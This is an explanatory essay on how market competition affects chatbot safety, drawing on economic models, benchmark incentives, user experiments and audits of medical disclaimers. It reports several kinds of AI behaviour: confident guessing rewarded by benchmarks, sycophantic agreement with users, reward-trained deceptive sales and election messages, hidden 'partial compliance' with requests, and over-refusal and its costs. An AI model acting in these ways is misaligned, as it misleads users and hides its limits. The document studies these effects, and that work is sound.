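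The size of this effect depends on the number of firms, m, and on how similar their products are, which Tsoy measures from 0 to 1 with γ. A small cut in costs is worth (2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ) times as much to a single firm as to the industry. With five firms and a γ of 0.8, it is worth about 3.7 times as much.

The provider, by contrast, may do too little safety training. Suppose that more training would cost it $60,000 and be worth $20,000 to each of five agencies, or $100,000 in total. The training is worth doing, but if the provider has half of the bargaining power and charges by subscription, it can collect only about $50,000 of that value in fees, so it doesn't do it. The agencies would pay more if they bargained as a group, but each bargains alone.

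Tsoy says the provider may invest too little in safety, but this isn't certain, because the agencies' rivalry also makes them willing to pay more for a safe model than the industry's profit would justify. Making the provider share the existing costs of accidents wouldn't change how much anyone invests, since the provider would pass its share on through higher fees. New liability, on top of what the agencies already pay, would usually increase safety spending if training can prevent most of the accidents.

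Downstream firms spend more on safety than would maximise industry profit, but we can infer little from this about how much safety their customers need. Adding competitors doesn't always make products safer, because it leaves each firm with less profit to protect. For example, suppose firms add their own safety training and halve their accident costs when they double their safety data. With γ at 0.8, going from two firms to five lowers the level of safety they choose by about a fifth, even though they still spend more than would maximise industry profit. If there are enough firms, the provider may do all the safety training itself, in which case adding more firms increases safety.

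Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that become steadily rarer with more training data. Tsoy assumes that the companies have already found the best balance between safety and usefulness and need data only to get closer to it, so more safety training never makes the language model less useful. This removes the conflict at the centre of the race model and of the model by Jagadeesan and colleagues, in which safeguards send users to a less careful newcomer. Tsoy also assumes that the companies are alike, that the language model gives none of them enough of an advantage to drive out the others, and that regulators enforce their rules perfectly.

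The most important assumption in Tsoy's model, for the backlash claim, is that a firm's losses rise in proportion to the number of accidents it causes. But as the condition for customer discipline showed, a company may lose nothing from a flaw that nobody notices. Tsoy's result therefore describes the effect of competition when backlash already punishes firms for accidents.

Tsoy's paper is also about rivalry between travel agencies more than between OpenAI and Google. Tsoy sketches a version with several providers and expects them to invest as much as a single one would. These providers compete over fees, and none can win customers by releasing an untested model first. ChatGPT doesn't fit the paper well, because OpenAI both makes the model and sells the product to the public. OpenAI has no fee to negotiate with another company for ChatGPT, so the problem of the underpaid provider doesn't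 arise there.

### Why silence should count as bad news

The models so far are about how safe companies choose to make a product, but companies also choose what to tell people about it. According to the competition claim, rivalry leads them to keep quiet about flaws, but a famous result in economics suggests the opposite.

In 1981, Sanford Grossman, in "The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality", and Paul Milgrom, in "Good News and Bad News", separately asked what buyers should think of a seller who could prove how good a product is but says nothing.

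Suppose five chatbots are worth $100, $80, $60, $40 and $20 a year to a user, depending on how reliable they are. Each company knows its own chatbot's value and can prove it for free. Users can't tell the chatbots apart, so if every company stays silent, they pay the average value, $60. The company with the $100 chatbot therefore publishes its results. The other four are worth $50 on average, so the company with the $80 chatbot publishes too. That brings the average down to $40, and the company with the $60 chatbot follows. The last two are worth $30 on average, so the company with the $40 chatbot also publishes. Only the company with the worst chatbot stays silent, and users can infer that its chatbot is worth $20.

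The argument doesn't need a law that forces companies to disclose. It doesn't even need competition, because a monopolist with a good product also wants buyers to know. But it needs several other things:

- Companies can stay silent but can't lie, because buyers can check a claim or a court will punish a false one.
- Disclosure costs little. If it cost $15 in the example, the company with the $40 chatbot would gain only $10 by publishing and would stay silent along with the worst.
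- The company knows how good its product is, and buyers know that it knows.
- Buyers notice when information is missing and think the worst.
- Buyers agree on what makes one product better than another.

Chatbots fail most of these tests to some degree. A chatbot has no single error rate, since it may be excellent at arithmetic and poor at drug interactions. A company can publish only the benchmarks on which its chatbot does well, and few users would know which ones were missing. The company itself may not know how safe its chatbot is. Askell and colleagues point out that even people who understand a system's technical details may find its safety very hard to measure.

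Grossman and Milgrom's result depends on buyers being suspicious of sellers who don't disclose, which is probably its weakest assumption. A hospital buying software can demand test results and reject a supplier that refuses. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash is unlikely to wonder why the company hasn't published its error rate for rashes. The result therefore gives more reason to expect disclosure to large business customers than to the public.

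### Why rivals may not expose a hidden cost

A rival could still tell the public what a company leaves out, but "Shrouded Attributes" (Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson, 2006) explains why it might not. The paper examines costs that some customers overlook when they choose a product, such as the price of printer ink or hotel extras.

Suppose a hotel room costs $100 to supply. Hotels also charge $40 for parking and other extras, which cost almost nothing to provide. Half of the guests don't think about the extras when they book and end up paying the $40. The other half know about them and spend $10 to avoid them, for example by parking further away. A hotel collects an average of $20 per guest from extras, so competition pushes the price of a room down to $80. The unaware guests pay $120 in all, and the aware ones pay $90.

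Now suppose one hotel includes the extras, charges $100 and advertises that its rivals have hidden fees. A guest who sees the advertisement can pay $100 there, or take a rival's $80 room and spend $10 on avoiding the fees, for a total of $90. The honest hotel has therefore paid to teach people how to get a better deal elsewhere, and adding more hotels to the market wouldn't change that.

The result depends on the numbers. If only a fifth of guests were unaware, extras would bring in an average of $8 and the room price would be $92. An aware guest would then pay $102 at a hotel with hidden fees and would prefer the honest one. Aware guests would also choose the honest hotel if avoiding the fees cost $30 instead of $10.

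Part of this applies to chatbot errors. People who know that chatbots hallucinate can check important answers, while people who don't know this may act on false ones. A company that advertises the danger teaches people to check. Once people check, they may as well use whichever chatbot is cheapest or most capable, even if it makes more mistakes.

The analogy fails for bad advice because the hotel collects $40 from a guest who forgot about parking, while a chatbot company earns nothing extra when someone follows the advice. At most, the company saves the money it would have spent preventing the error, which it could use to lower its price. The analogy works better for a companion chatbot that keeps lonely people talking and charges them for more messages, because the company profits from a cost that users didn't foresee.

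Checking can also take far more effort than parking down the street, especially for medical answers. When it does, people who know about the errors should prefer a more accurate chatbot. By Gabaix and Laibson's logic, the company that makes one should then want to expose the errors, provided it can prove its chatbot is more accurate.

Many users have also heard that chatbots make things up, but they can't tell which answers are wrong. They can't learn this from a rival's advertisements either, but the chatbot could help by saying when it doesn't know.

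### Why tests reward a confident guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, September 2025) argues that companies compete partly through scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and that these scores give them a reason to build chatbots that don't admit ignorance. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI.

Hallucinations originate in training rather than competition, partly because some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern that a language model could learn. Kalai and colleagues show that, under simplified conditions, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. Later training is meant to fix such errors, and they asked why it hasn't fixed them all. OpenAI's summary for the public, *Why language models hallucinate*,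 points out that a model can decline to answer when it isn't sure.

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If the model's best guess has a chance p of being right, guessing earns p points on average. Guessing therefore scores better on average than saying "I don't know" whenever p is above 0.

Suppose two AI models take a test of 100 questions, and each can answer 60 correctly without guessing. One answers "I don't know" to the rest and scores 60. The other guesses on the remaining 40, gets 4 right and scores 64. The second model ranks higher, although it gave 36 wrong answers and the first gave none.

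Kalai and colleagues looked at how ten well-known benchmarks score the answer "I don't know". Nine gave it no credit. The tenth, WildBench, gave it partial credit, but its instructions could still lead graders to score it below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

The remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers. If each wrong answer loses the model L points, its best rule follows in three steps.

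1. An answer earns p − (1 − p)L points on average, and "I don't know" still earns 0.
2. Answering is therefore better if p > (1 − p)L, which is the same as p > L/(1 + L).
3. To make the model answer only when its confidence is above some threshold, t, set L/(1 + L) equal to t. This gives L = t/(1 − t).

A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point, 75% requires 3, and 90% requires 9. With a penalty of 3, the guessing model in the example would score −44 instead of 64, while the honest one would still score 60.

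Exams for people have long penalized wrong answers, and so have some tests for hallucination. Kalai and colleagues also want each question to state the penalty, so that a model can guess when the penalty is small and hold back when it is large. They want the benchmarks that companies already compete on to adopt these penalties too, because a separate test for hallucination won't matter much if every famous test still rewards guessing.

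A later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 and added an experiment with four leading models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers asked each model 4,326 factual questions and tried a simple safeguard, in which the model answered twice and declined to answer if its two answers disagreed.

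With ordinary scoring, the safeguard reduced the number of both wrong and right answers, so a company that wanted a high score would have left it out. Kalai and colleagues then told the models the penalty for a mistake. At penalties of 1, 3 and 9, each model scored higher with the safeguard than without it. Each also scored higher with no penalty, but in that case the researchers had changed the method and asked the model to pick the better of its two answers. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question.

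The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it is less clear how much it explains about real chatbots, because the experiment measures what a score rewards, not why a company trained its model in a particular way. One of the paper's own examples suggests that companies don't decide on scores alone. OpenAI's o4-mini gets more than three quarters of the questions on the same test wrong, but it scores slightly higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy because it answers nearly all of them. OpenAI still released GPT-5-mini, the more cautious model.

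Still, on this argument, competition could hide a chatbot's limitations without anyone intending to. Engineers keep whichever version scores best on benchmarks, and that version tends to present guesses as facts. A company that trains its chatbot to admit ignorance scores lower than rivals that don't, so each company has a reason to wait for its rivals or the people who run the benchmarks to change first.

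Later papers have tried to make the stated penalties work in practice. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that training with one fixed penalty produces a model with one fixed threshold, so a company that wants more caution about medicine than about film trivia would generally have to train again. It proposes a method for training a single model to follow whatever threshold the user or company sets. *I-CALM* (2026) states the rewards and penalties in the instructions given to a finished chatbot, without changing the model or the benchmarks, so a company can try it without waiting for its rivals.

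## Experiments on what users reward and how models adapt to it

Users could offset the effect of benchmarks that reward guessing if they preferred an honest refusal to a confident falsehood, because companies want to please users as well as score well on tests. Several research teams have asked people to rate chatbots that refuse, guess, criticise or flatter. The ratings mostly push companies in the same direction as the benchmarks, though less so when people judge the chatbot as a whole.

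### Right answers, wrong answers and no answer

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 adults in the United States 18 questions each, with a chatbot's replies. The questions covered everyday subjects such as health, law and finance. Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5. Unless the reply was a refusal, they also rated how accurate it seemed.

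The researchers divided participants among five versions of the chatbot. One answered all 18 questions, two refused 2 of them, and two refused 4. In each pair, one version explained its refusals and the other didn't. The explanation was a short statement that the chatbot hadn't found enough information or had found conflicting information. In every version, half the answers the chatbot gave were true and half were false. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written all the answers in advance, and the researchers had checked which were true.

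Participants were most satisfied with true answers, less satisfied with false ones and least satisfied with refusals. They preferred false answers to refusals even though they rated the false answers, on average, about 0.8 points less accurate than the true ones.

In the averages that Nahar and colleagues report, a true answer earned about 0.75 points more satisfaction than a false one, and a false answer earned roughly 1.6 points more than a refusal. A company that looked only at these ratings would gain about twice as much satisfaction by replacing a refusal with a false answer as by replacing a false answer with a true one. Most benchmarks, by contrast, don't score a wrong answer higher than a refusal.

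Explaining a refusal helped when refusals were rare. With two refusals in 18 questions, an explanation raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91, still well below the rating for a false answer. With four, satisfaction rose from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could be chance. Keeping refusals rare isn't easy. Nahar and colleagues cite a test in which one version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had the lowest hallucination rate of the models compared but refused 57% of the questions it should have answered.

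In this experiment, refusals didn't give the chatbot a reputation for answering only when it is sure, as a careful company might hope they would. Participants rated the other answers from the refusing versions no more accurate than those from the version that never refused. They were right, because half of the answers were false in every version. A real chatbot that refuses when it doesn't know should get more of its remaining answers right, and users might learn to value this over weeks of use. The experiment used only eighteen prepared replies, so it couldn't show whether they would.

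The results look better for cautious companies when people judge the chatbot as a whole. At the end, participants rated it on qualities such as competence, trustworthiness and usefulness, and on whether they would use it in future. Average scores didn't differ detectably among the five versions. A company that tracks satisfaction with each reply will therefore see refusals lower it, but may find almost no effect if it asks users what they think of the product.

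People who strongly dislike uncertainty were an exception, rating the chatbot that never refused about 0.4 points higher than the ones that did. They were also worse at telling true answers from false ones, so invented answers are more likely to mislead them.

The participants in the experiment had not asked the questions themselves, and believing a false answer had no consequences for them. Someone who has already acted on bad advice about a medicine may feel differently about refusals.

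### Refusing unsafe requests

When a chatbot refuses on safety grounds, it could usually answer, but the company doesn't want it to. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied how people react to these refusals. They asked 480 people to imagine sending requests for harmless or harmful reasons. For example, a person might want classic jokes for a coffee-table book, or to rework them to offend a particular group. Each participant rated eight replies on measures such as helpfulness, frustration and willingness to use the chatbot again.

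People liked full answers best, whether they were playing someone with good or bad intentions. They liked flat refusals least, and rated refusals that gave a reason or offered help with something safer somewhat higher. Of the ways of holding back, they preferred partial compliance, in which the chatbot gives general information on the topic, leaves out anything that someone could act on, and doesn't mention that it is holding back. Partial compliance lowered scores on the positive measures less than half as much as a flat refusal did.

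This suggests that a company could keep a safeguard and still please its users, as long as it hid the safeguard from them. Zheng and colleagues say partial compliance creates an illusion of compliance. They see it as a promising way to design safer chatbots, and it may be, but a user with a legitimate need would get a vague answer and no hint that a better one exists. After a flat refusal, that user would at least know to look elsewhere.

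The participants were role-playing and read single replies that GPT-4o had written beforehand, so their frustration may have been milder than that of someone with a real need. The ratings also came only from the person making the request, not from people who might be offended by the reworked jokes.

Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena send a request to two unnamed models and compare the replies side by side, whereas each person in the study by Zheng and colleagues saw one reply to each request. Visitors vote for the better reply, and the site turns the votes into a public ranking. According to Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, Stefan Pasch's 2025 study of about 50,000 of these votes found that a model's win rate fell from 36% to 8% when it refused on ethical grounds. (Visitors can also declare a tie, so an ordinary reply wins less than half the time.) A company that wants a high place in the ranking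 therefore has a reason to make its model refuse less.

Refusing may not cause the whole drop in Pasch's figures, because requests that trigger ethical refusals differ from ordinary ones. Visitors also lose nothing by voting for another model, unlike people who give up a chatbot they use every day.

Pavel Kireyev, who teaches at the London School of Economics, asked whether users stop writing to a chatbot after it refuses a request. Simply comparing refused users with those who got an answer would be misleading. Suppose that 50% of people with harmless requests write again after the first reply, but only 30% of people with risky requests do, whatever reply they get. If a model refuses the risky requests and answers the harmless ones, the share of users who write again will be 20 percentage points lower among those it refused, even though the refusals made no difference.

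Kireyev's solution relies on chatbots choosing their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse a request in one conversation and answer it in another. In one pair of conversations, the open model Vicuna received the same request for a violent speech by a gangster. The user left after it refused in one conversation and carried on after it answered in the other. One pair proves nothing, but over thousands of conversations this randomness works much like the coin toss that decides which patients in a trial get the drug.

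The method has four steps:

1. An AI model reads the first reply in each conversation and labels it as a refusal or not.
2. Software turns each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a moderation tool scores how risky it is. Kireyev keeps only requests with some sign of risk.
3. Statistical models estimate how likely the chatbot was to refuse each request, and how likely the user was to write again after a refusal and after an answer.
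4. Kireyev uses these estimates to compare refused conversations with similar ones that the chatbot answered. The result is the average effect of a refusal on the people who received one.

This works only if the numbers and the risk score capture everything that affects both the refusal and the user's decision to stay. Kireyev can't rule out a hidden factor, but in six of the 13 main estimates, it would have to change the odds of a refusal more than threefold to overturn the result.

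Kireyev applied the method to 15 models in two public collections of real conversations, and some models appeared more than once with different groups of users. In seven of the 13 main estimates, a refusal reduced the share of people who wrote again by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. For one model, Koala, the unadjusted gap between refused users and others was 21 points, but the adjusted estimate was 3 points and may have been due to chance.

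The estimated penalty for refusing a request was largest for the original GPT-4 of March 2023, at 17 points, compared with 13 for the November 2023 version and 10 for the January 2024 version. For GPT-4o, the penalty was about 8 points among ordinary users and 3 in a sample with many more risky requests.

Some people keep chatting because a refusal has annoyed them. In the sample with many risky requests, 78% of the non-empty follow-up messages that GPT-3.5 users sent after a refusal repeated the forbidden request or pushed it further. Continued use is therefore a poor sign of satisfaction, and an early departure may even mean that the safeguard worked.

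The study measures whether someone sends one more message, not whether they cancel a subscription or switch to a rival. The conversations also come from sites popular with enthusiasts and testers, and the models are now old. But the method costs only about 30 cents per 1,000 conversations, so any company can use it on its own records. The company could then estimate how many users it loses by refusing, but its records would not show the harm that refusals prevent. Kireyev warns that someone could use the method to cut refusals of harmful requests in order to increase engagement.

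### Taking the user's side

A chatbot can also please people by agreeing with them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, reported two experiments on this with 1,604 people. They added a third when the paper appeared in *Science* under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), bringing the total to 2,405.

The researchers first measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what users had done. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong in every one of these posts, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases.

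In the first experiment, participants imagined themselves in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either backed them or told them they were wrong. In the second, the researchers repeated this but told some participants that a person had written the reply. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table compares people who got a flattering reply with people who got a critical one.

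| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, human or AI author | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real dispute, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the dispute. After a critical reply, 75% of them apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after a flattering one.

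People nevertheless preferred the flattering replies, rating their quality 9% higher in the 2025 paper and 9% to 15% higher once the third experiment was included. They trusted the flattering chatbot 6% to 9% more and were 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. Telling people that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but had no detectable effect on how much the reply swayed them.

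Backlash is unlikely to fix a flaw like this. Participants often called the flattering chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest", so they saw nothing to complain about. Part of the harm falls on a friend or partner who never gets an apology and doesn't know a chatbot was involved.

However, Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval, so the results may partly reflect a dislike of criticism. They left out a neutral reply because participants tended to read neutrality as approval. Willingness to return was also only an intention that participants stated after one conversation.

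Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared GPT-5.4-mini's default behaviour with versions instructed to be objective, mildly flattering or strongly flattering. The default was already quite agreeable, endorsing the user's stated opinion 72% of the time on one test, compared with 55% for the objective version and 89% for the strongly flattering one. When a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer on a test of facts, the objective version was right 82% of the time, the default 60% and the strongly flattering version 9%.

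In one experiment, 200 people discussed policy questions such as a four-day working week with one of these versions. In another, 198 people used one to improve their emails. They rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, and less trustworthy than the default. Neither flattering version got better ratings than the default. The emails were about equally good with all four versions.

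So a company had nothing to gain from making this chatbot more flattering, but it risked losing users' approval by making it more accurate under pressure. Users may even object to flattery that becomes too obvious, as they did in 2025, when OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o. But with only about 50 people for each version in each experiment, Naveed and Fain could have missed a modest preference for the more flattering versions.

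Ratings taken after one conversation would exaggerate the appeal of flattery if people tired of it over time. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) report a three-week study that assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it in 12 conversations.

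Throughout the three weeks, people who used the flattering version of the chatbot felt more understood and found the conversations more helpful than people who used the neutral one. Their sense of being understood also grew faster, even though the chatbot remembered nothing from earlier sessions. By the end, they were almost as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family.

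They were also slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people, scoring 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. Someone who notices this is more likely to blame their friends than the chatbot. Because the researchers paid people to complete all 12 conversations, the study can't show whether they would have kept coming back on their own. It also lasted only three weeks, while someone may use a chatbot for years.

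A pleasant manner can also hide factual errors. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 people six factual questions, with help from a chatbot that was right half the time. Participants could look up the answers elsewhere, and some checked every answer while others checked none. When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with it more often if its style was warm rather than neutral. If warmth makes people less likely to notice mistakes, companies have less reason to fear losing customers over them.

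### Users who reward candour

In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people had short conversations with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without knowing which was which, and then chose the one they would most like to continue with. Just under 55% chose the flattering chatbot, mainly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. They were no more likely than people who chose the other chatbots to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

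A majority chose flattery, but competition could help the 45% of people who chose something else. Suppose two companies offer flattering chatbots and split the people who want one, so that each gets about 27%. A third company could do better with a more candid chatbot, since up to 45% of people might prefer it. Competition would then produce variety instead of more flattery. But some of the 45% wanted a neutral chatbot and others a challenging one, and a single company can offer all three styles as settings. Ibrahim and colleagues also point out that offering a choice does not help the people who choose flattery.

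Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted in AI. The experiments suggest that people do want honesty when it causes them little inconvenience. Nahar's participants preferred true answers to false ones, and a few refusals didn't spoil most people's opinion of the chatbot. But they were much less pleased when they wanted an answer and the chatbot admitted it didn't know, and Naveed and Fain's participants were less pleased by an assistant that kept its position when challenged.

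### Training a model to win

Users' preferences affect chatbots partly through training. Companies use people's ratings of replies to build a reward model, a program that predicts how highly people would rate a reply. They then train the chatbot to give replies that the reward model scores highly. If people rate guesses above refusals, as in Nahar's experiment, this training can teach a chatbot to guess.

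Chatbots don't automatically become whatever users like most, since the companies' own rules and the quirks of reward models also affect the result. Zheng and colleagues tested five reward models, and GPT-4o acting as a judge, on the same kinds of refusal they had shown to people. The models often ranked partial compliance last, although people had liked it best of all the ways of refusing. Some gave their top score to flat refusals of requests with a harmful purpose. The nine chatbots in the study also seldom used partial compliance.

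In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) removed most of these complications and trained two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, solely to win over an audience. The models had to sell products, campaign for political candidates or write social media posts about news events. El and Zou gave them a real product description, candidate biography or news article to work from and told them to stay truthful.

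For each one, the model wrote two competing messages. A simulated audience of 20 people, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different personalities, commented on both and chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model in one of two ways:

- With rejection fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate the message that most of the audience chose, along with the reasoning it had written before that message. The losing message was thrown away.
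- With text feedback, the model did the same but also learned to predict the audience's comments, which could teach it why a message had won.

El and Zou then tested the trained models on new products, candidates and articles. In the table, the gain is how many percentage points above 50% the trained model scored in contests against its untrained version. The other figures are the share of messages in which GPT-4o, acting as a checker, found product misrepresentation or disinformation.

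| Task and model | False messages before training | Gain, rejection fine-tuning | False messages after | Gain, text feedback | False messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.9% | 0.1 | 1.4% | 0.5 | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 2.3% | 6.3 | 2.4% | 5.9 | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 5.7% | 2.4 | 7.0% | 3.0 | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 5.1% | 4.2 | 6.4% | 4.9 | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 1.7% | 5.4 | 4.0% | 7.5 | 4.8% |
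| Social media, Llama | 7.8% | 2.8 | 6.6% | 2.4 | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six rows. One trained model told customers that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Populist rhetoric in the campaign messages rose from 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to about 25% for Llama. The share of social media posts that encouraged harmful behaviour increased slightly but remained below 2%.

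El and Zou's headline figures need careful reading. Their summary reports a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, which is an increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales gain comes from rejection fine-tuning and the rise in deception comes from text feedback. The election figures combine results from two different models.

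The table also fits the idea of a bargain less well than the title suggests. Qwen's misrepresentation of products rose by more than half with rejection fine-tuning, but its sales hardly improved. Llama became more popular on social media while spreading less disinformation. El and Zou mainly compare each model with itself before training, so some of the extra falsehoods could come from further training of any kind rather than from the audience's preferences.

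El and Zou cite research warning that simulated audiences can misrepresent human behaviour. They repeated the experiments with an audience based on demographic profiles, and also tested one result on humans. People chose the trained Llama's sales pitches over the untrained one's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%, which is close to the gain with the simulated customers. This is evidence that the training made the pitches more persuasive, but it doesn't show that the false claims were the reason.

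The simulated customers never received the product, which is the most important limit on what the experiment shows about backlash. They chose between two sales pitches and had almost no chance of noticing a lie, such as a false claim that the case was silicone, so they couldn't punish it with a bad review. The experiment would be a much better test of whether backlash restrains a model that has learned to sell if customers could check claims and remember who had misled them.

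Varying the number of sellers would also help. El and Zou always used two competing messages, and none of the other experiments changed how many companies were competing. A company with no rivals would also want to sell more and keep people talking, and it could train its chatbot the same way. Rivalry may make companies chase approval harder, but these experiments only show the likely results of doing so.

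## Audits of what chatbots admit and companies disclose

If companies shape their chatbots to please users, newer chatbots should warn less and decline fewer questions than older ones. Outsiders can check this by asking both the same questions. They can also measure how much each company publishes about its models.

### Warnings that a chatbot is not a doctor

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, asked 17 language models 500 medical questions, three times each. The questions came from popular web searches about symptoms, emergencies, medicines, mental health and test results. Disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers from the 2022 model, 12.4% from the 2023 models, 7.5% from the 2024 models and 0.97% from the 2025 models.

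An answer counted only if it included a statement that the model wasn't a medical professional or wasn't qualified to advise, in phrases such as "I am an AI". Advice to see a doctor didn't count because it doesn't describe the model's own limits, so a chatbot that sent every user to a doctor could score zero.

The starting figure is weak because only one model in the study dates from 2022, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the researchers questioned it in early 2025 along with all the others. Its rate of warnings also varied by subject, from 80.7% of answers about mental health to 0.3% of answers about the safety of medicines, so warnings about drug interactions can't have declined much.

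The evidence that disclaimers declined is much stronger than the evidence for the starting figure. The study included 2025 models from four companies, and each company's 2025 model gave fewer disclaimers than an older one.

| Company | Older model | Answers with a disclaimer | 2025 model | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo (2022) | 26.3% | GPT-4.5 | 0% |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash (2024) | 57.2% | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.1% |
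| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus (2024) | 7.3% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.8% |
| xAI | Grok Beta (2023) | 6% | Grok 3 | 0% |

Sharma and colleagues also showed models 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin, with questions such as "What does my mammogram mean?" They report that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure doesn't match their own results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. The other three 2025 models gave almost none, but a plain average of all four is still about 10%, which would mean that disclaimers about images fell by roughly half. Google's rate for chest X-rays rose from 54.1% with Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68.8% with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

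Other researchers have found far higher rates of disclaimers. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models in Cerebral Palsy*, GPT-4o included a disclaimer in 96.9% of its answers about hip X-rays. Sharma and colleagues had found rates as low as 1% to 2% in OpenAI's late-2024 models for chest X-rays and skin images. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, on back pain, reports disclaimers in 82.8% of answers to written questions and 28% of answers about images. For ChatGPT 5, the rates were 100% and 0%. The rate evidently depends heavily on what people ask and how researchers count, so a trend is convincing only within a single study.

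Pat Pataranutaporn, one of the researchers behind the HealthTap experiment, suggested in O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors* that companies may be dropping the warnings to win trust as they compete for users. He said that removing them makes people worry less about false advice and so use the product more. That is plausible, but a company with no rivals would also want its users to worry less.

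Better accuracy may also explain why models give fewer disclaimers. Sharma and colleagues found that models which read the images more accurately gave fewer disclaimers, with a correlation of −0.64. A company may reasonably think that a better model needs fewer warnings, though even an accurate model isn't a doctor. But newer models were generally both more accurate and less cautious, so accuracy and disclaimer rates would be correlated even if neither had caused the other.

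### Tests of newer models

Advice to see a doctor has persisted much better than the disclaimer. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 227 real patients' questions in July 2025 and found that 97% of the answers said the patient should consult a professional. The models also gave more urgent advice when the symptoms were more serious.

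The broadest test of 2026 models covers mental health. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) gave 41 models descriptions of 19 people, most of them with a psychiatric condition, and asked what the models would recommend. Each description had three versions, written as if by a clinician, a relative or the person described. Of the 35,055 answers, 85% advised consulting a professional, and 11% said that the model was an AI, was not a doctor or was not qualified.

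The 11% doesn't mean that disclaimers have recovered from 0.97% in 2025, because the two studies found very different rates for the same model. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave disclaimers in 80.7% of its answers about mental health in the first study and in 12% of its answers to people describing their own problems in the second.

The models in the second study also differed hugely from each other. Twenty-one of them gave a disclaimer in fewer than 2% of answers, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus gave one in 91%. Flathers and colleagues saw no clear pattern across generations. Still, their figures for people describing their own problems show declines in several product lines:

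| Product line | Said it was not a doctor or not qualified | Advised seeing a professional |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash, 2.5 to 3.7 | 31% to 1% | 98% to 93% |
| Grok, 4.3 to 4.6 | 56% to 40% | 98% to 100% |
| Kimi, K2.6 to K3 | 27% to 1% | 99% to 95% |
| Qwen Plus, 3.5 to 3.7 | 91% to 51% | 99% to 100% |
| GPT, 4.1 to 5.6 Sol | 5% to 0% | 96% to 100% |
| Claude Opus, 4.5 to 5 | 2% to 3% | 86% to 96% |

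Companies that wanted to remove everything unflattering from their chatbots' answers would presumably have removed referrals too, since a referral sends the user to someone else. The companies may have kept referrals because they are good medical practice, or for fear of lawsuits. Either way, users still learn from a referral that the chatbot's answer isn't enough, though they don't learn that it may be wrong.

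The lasting differences between companies are also hard to explain by competition alone. Grok competes for the same users as ChatGPT, yet it gave a disclaimer in two out of five answers. If users punished disclaimers severely, xAI would have had a strong reason to remove them all.

All these researchers except those who studied back pain and hip X-rays are known to have used the companies' developer interfaces, so they would have missed any standing notice that a company shows beside the chat in its own app.

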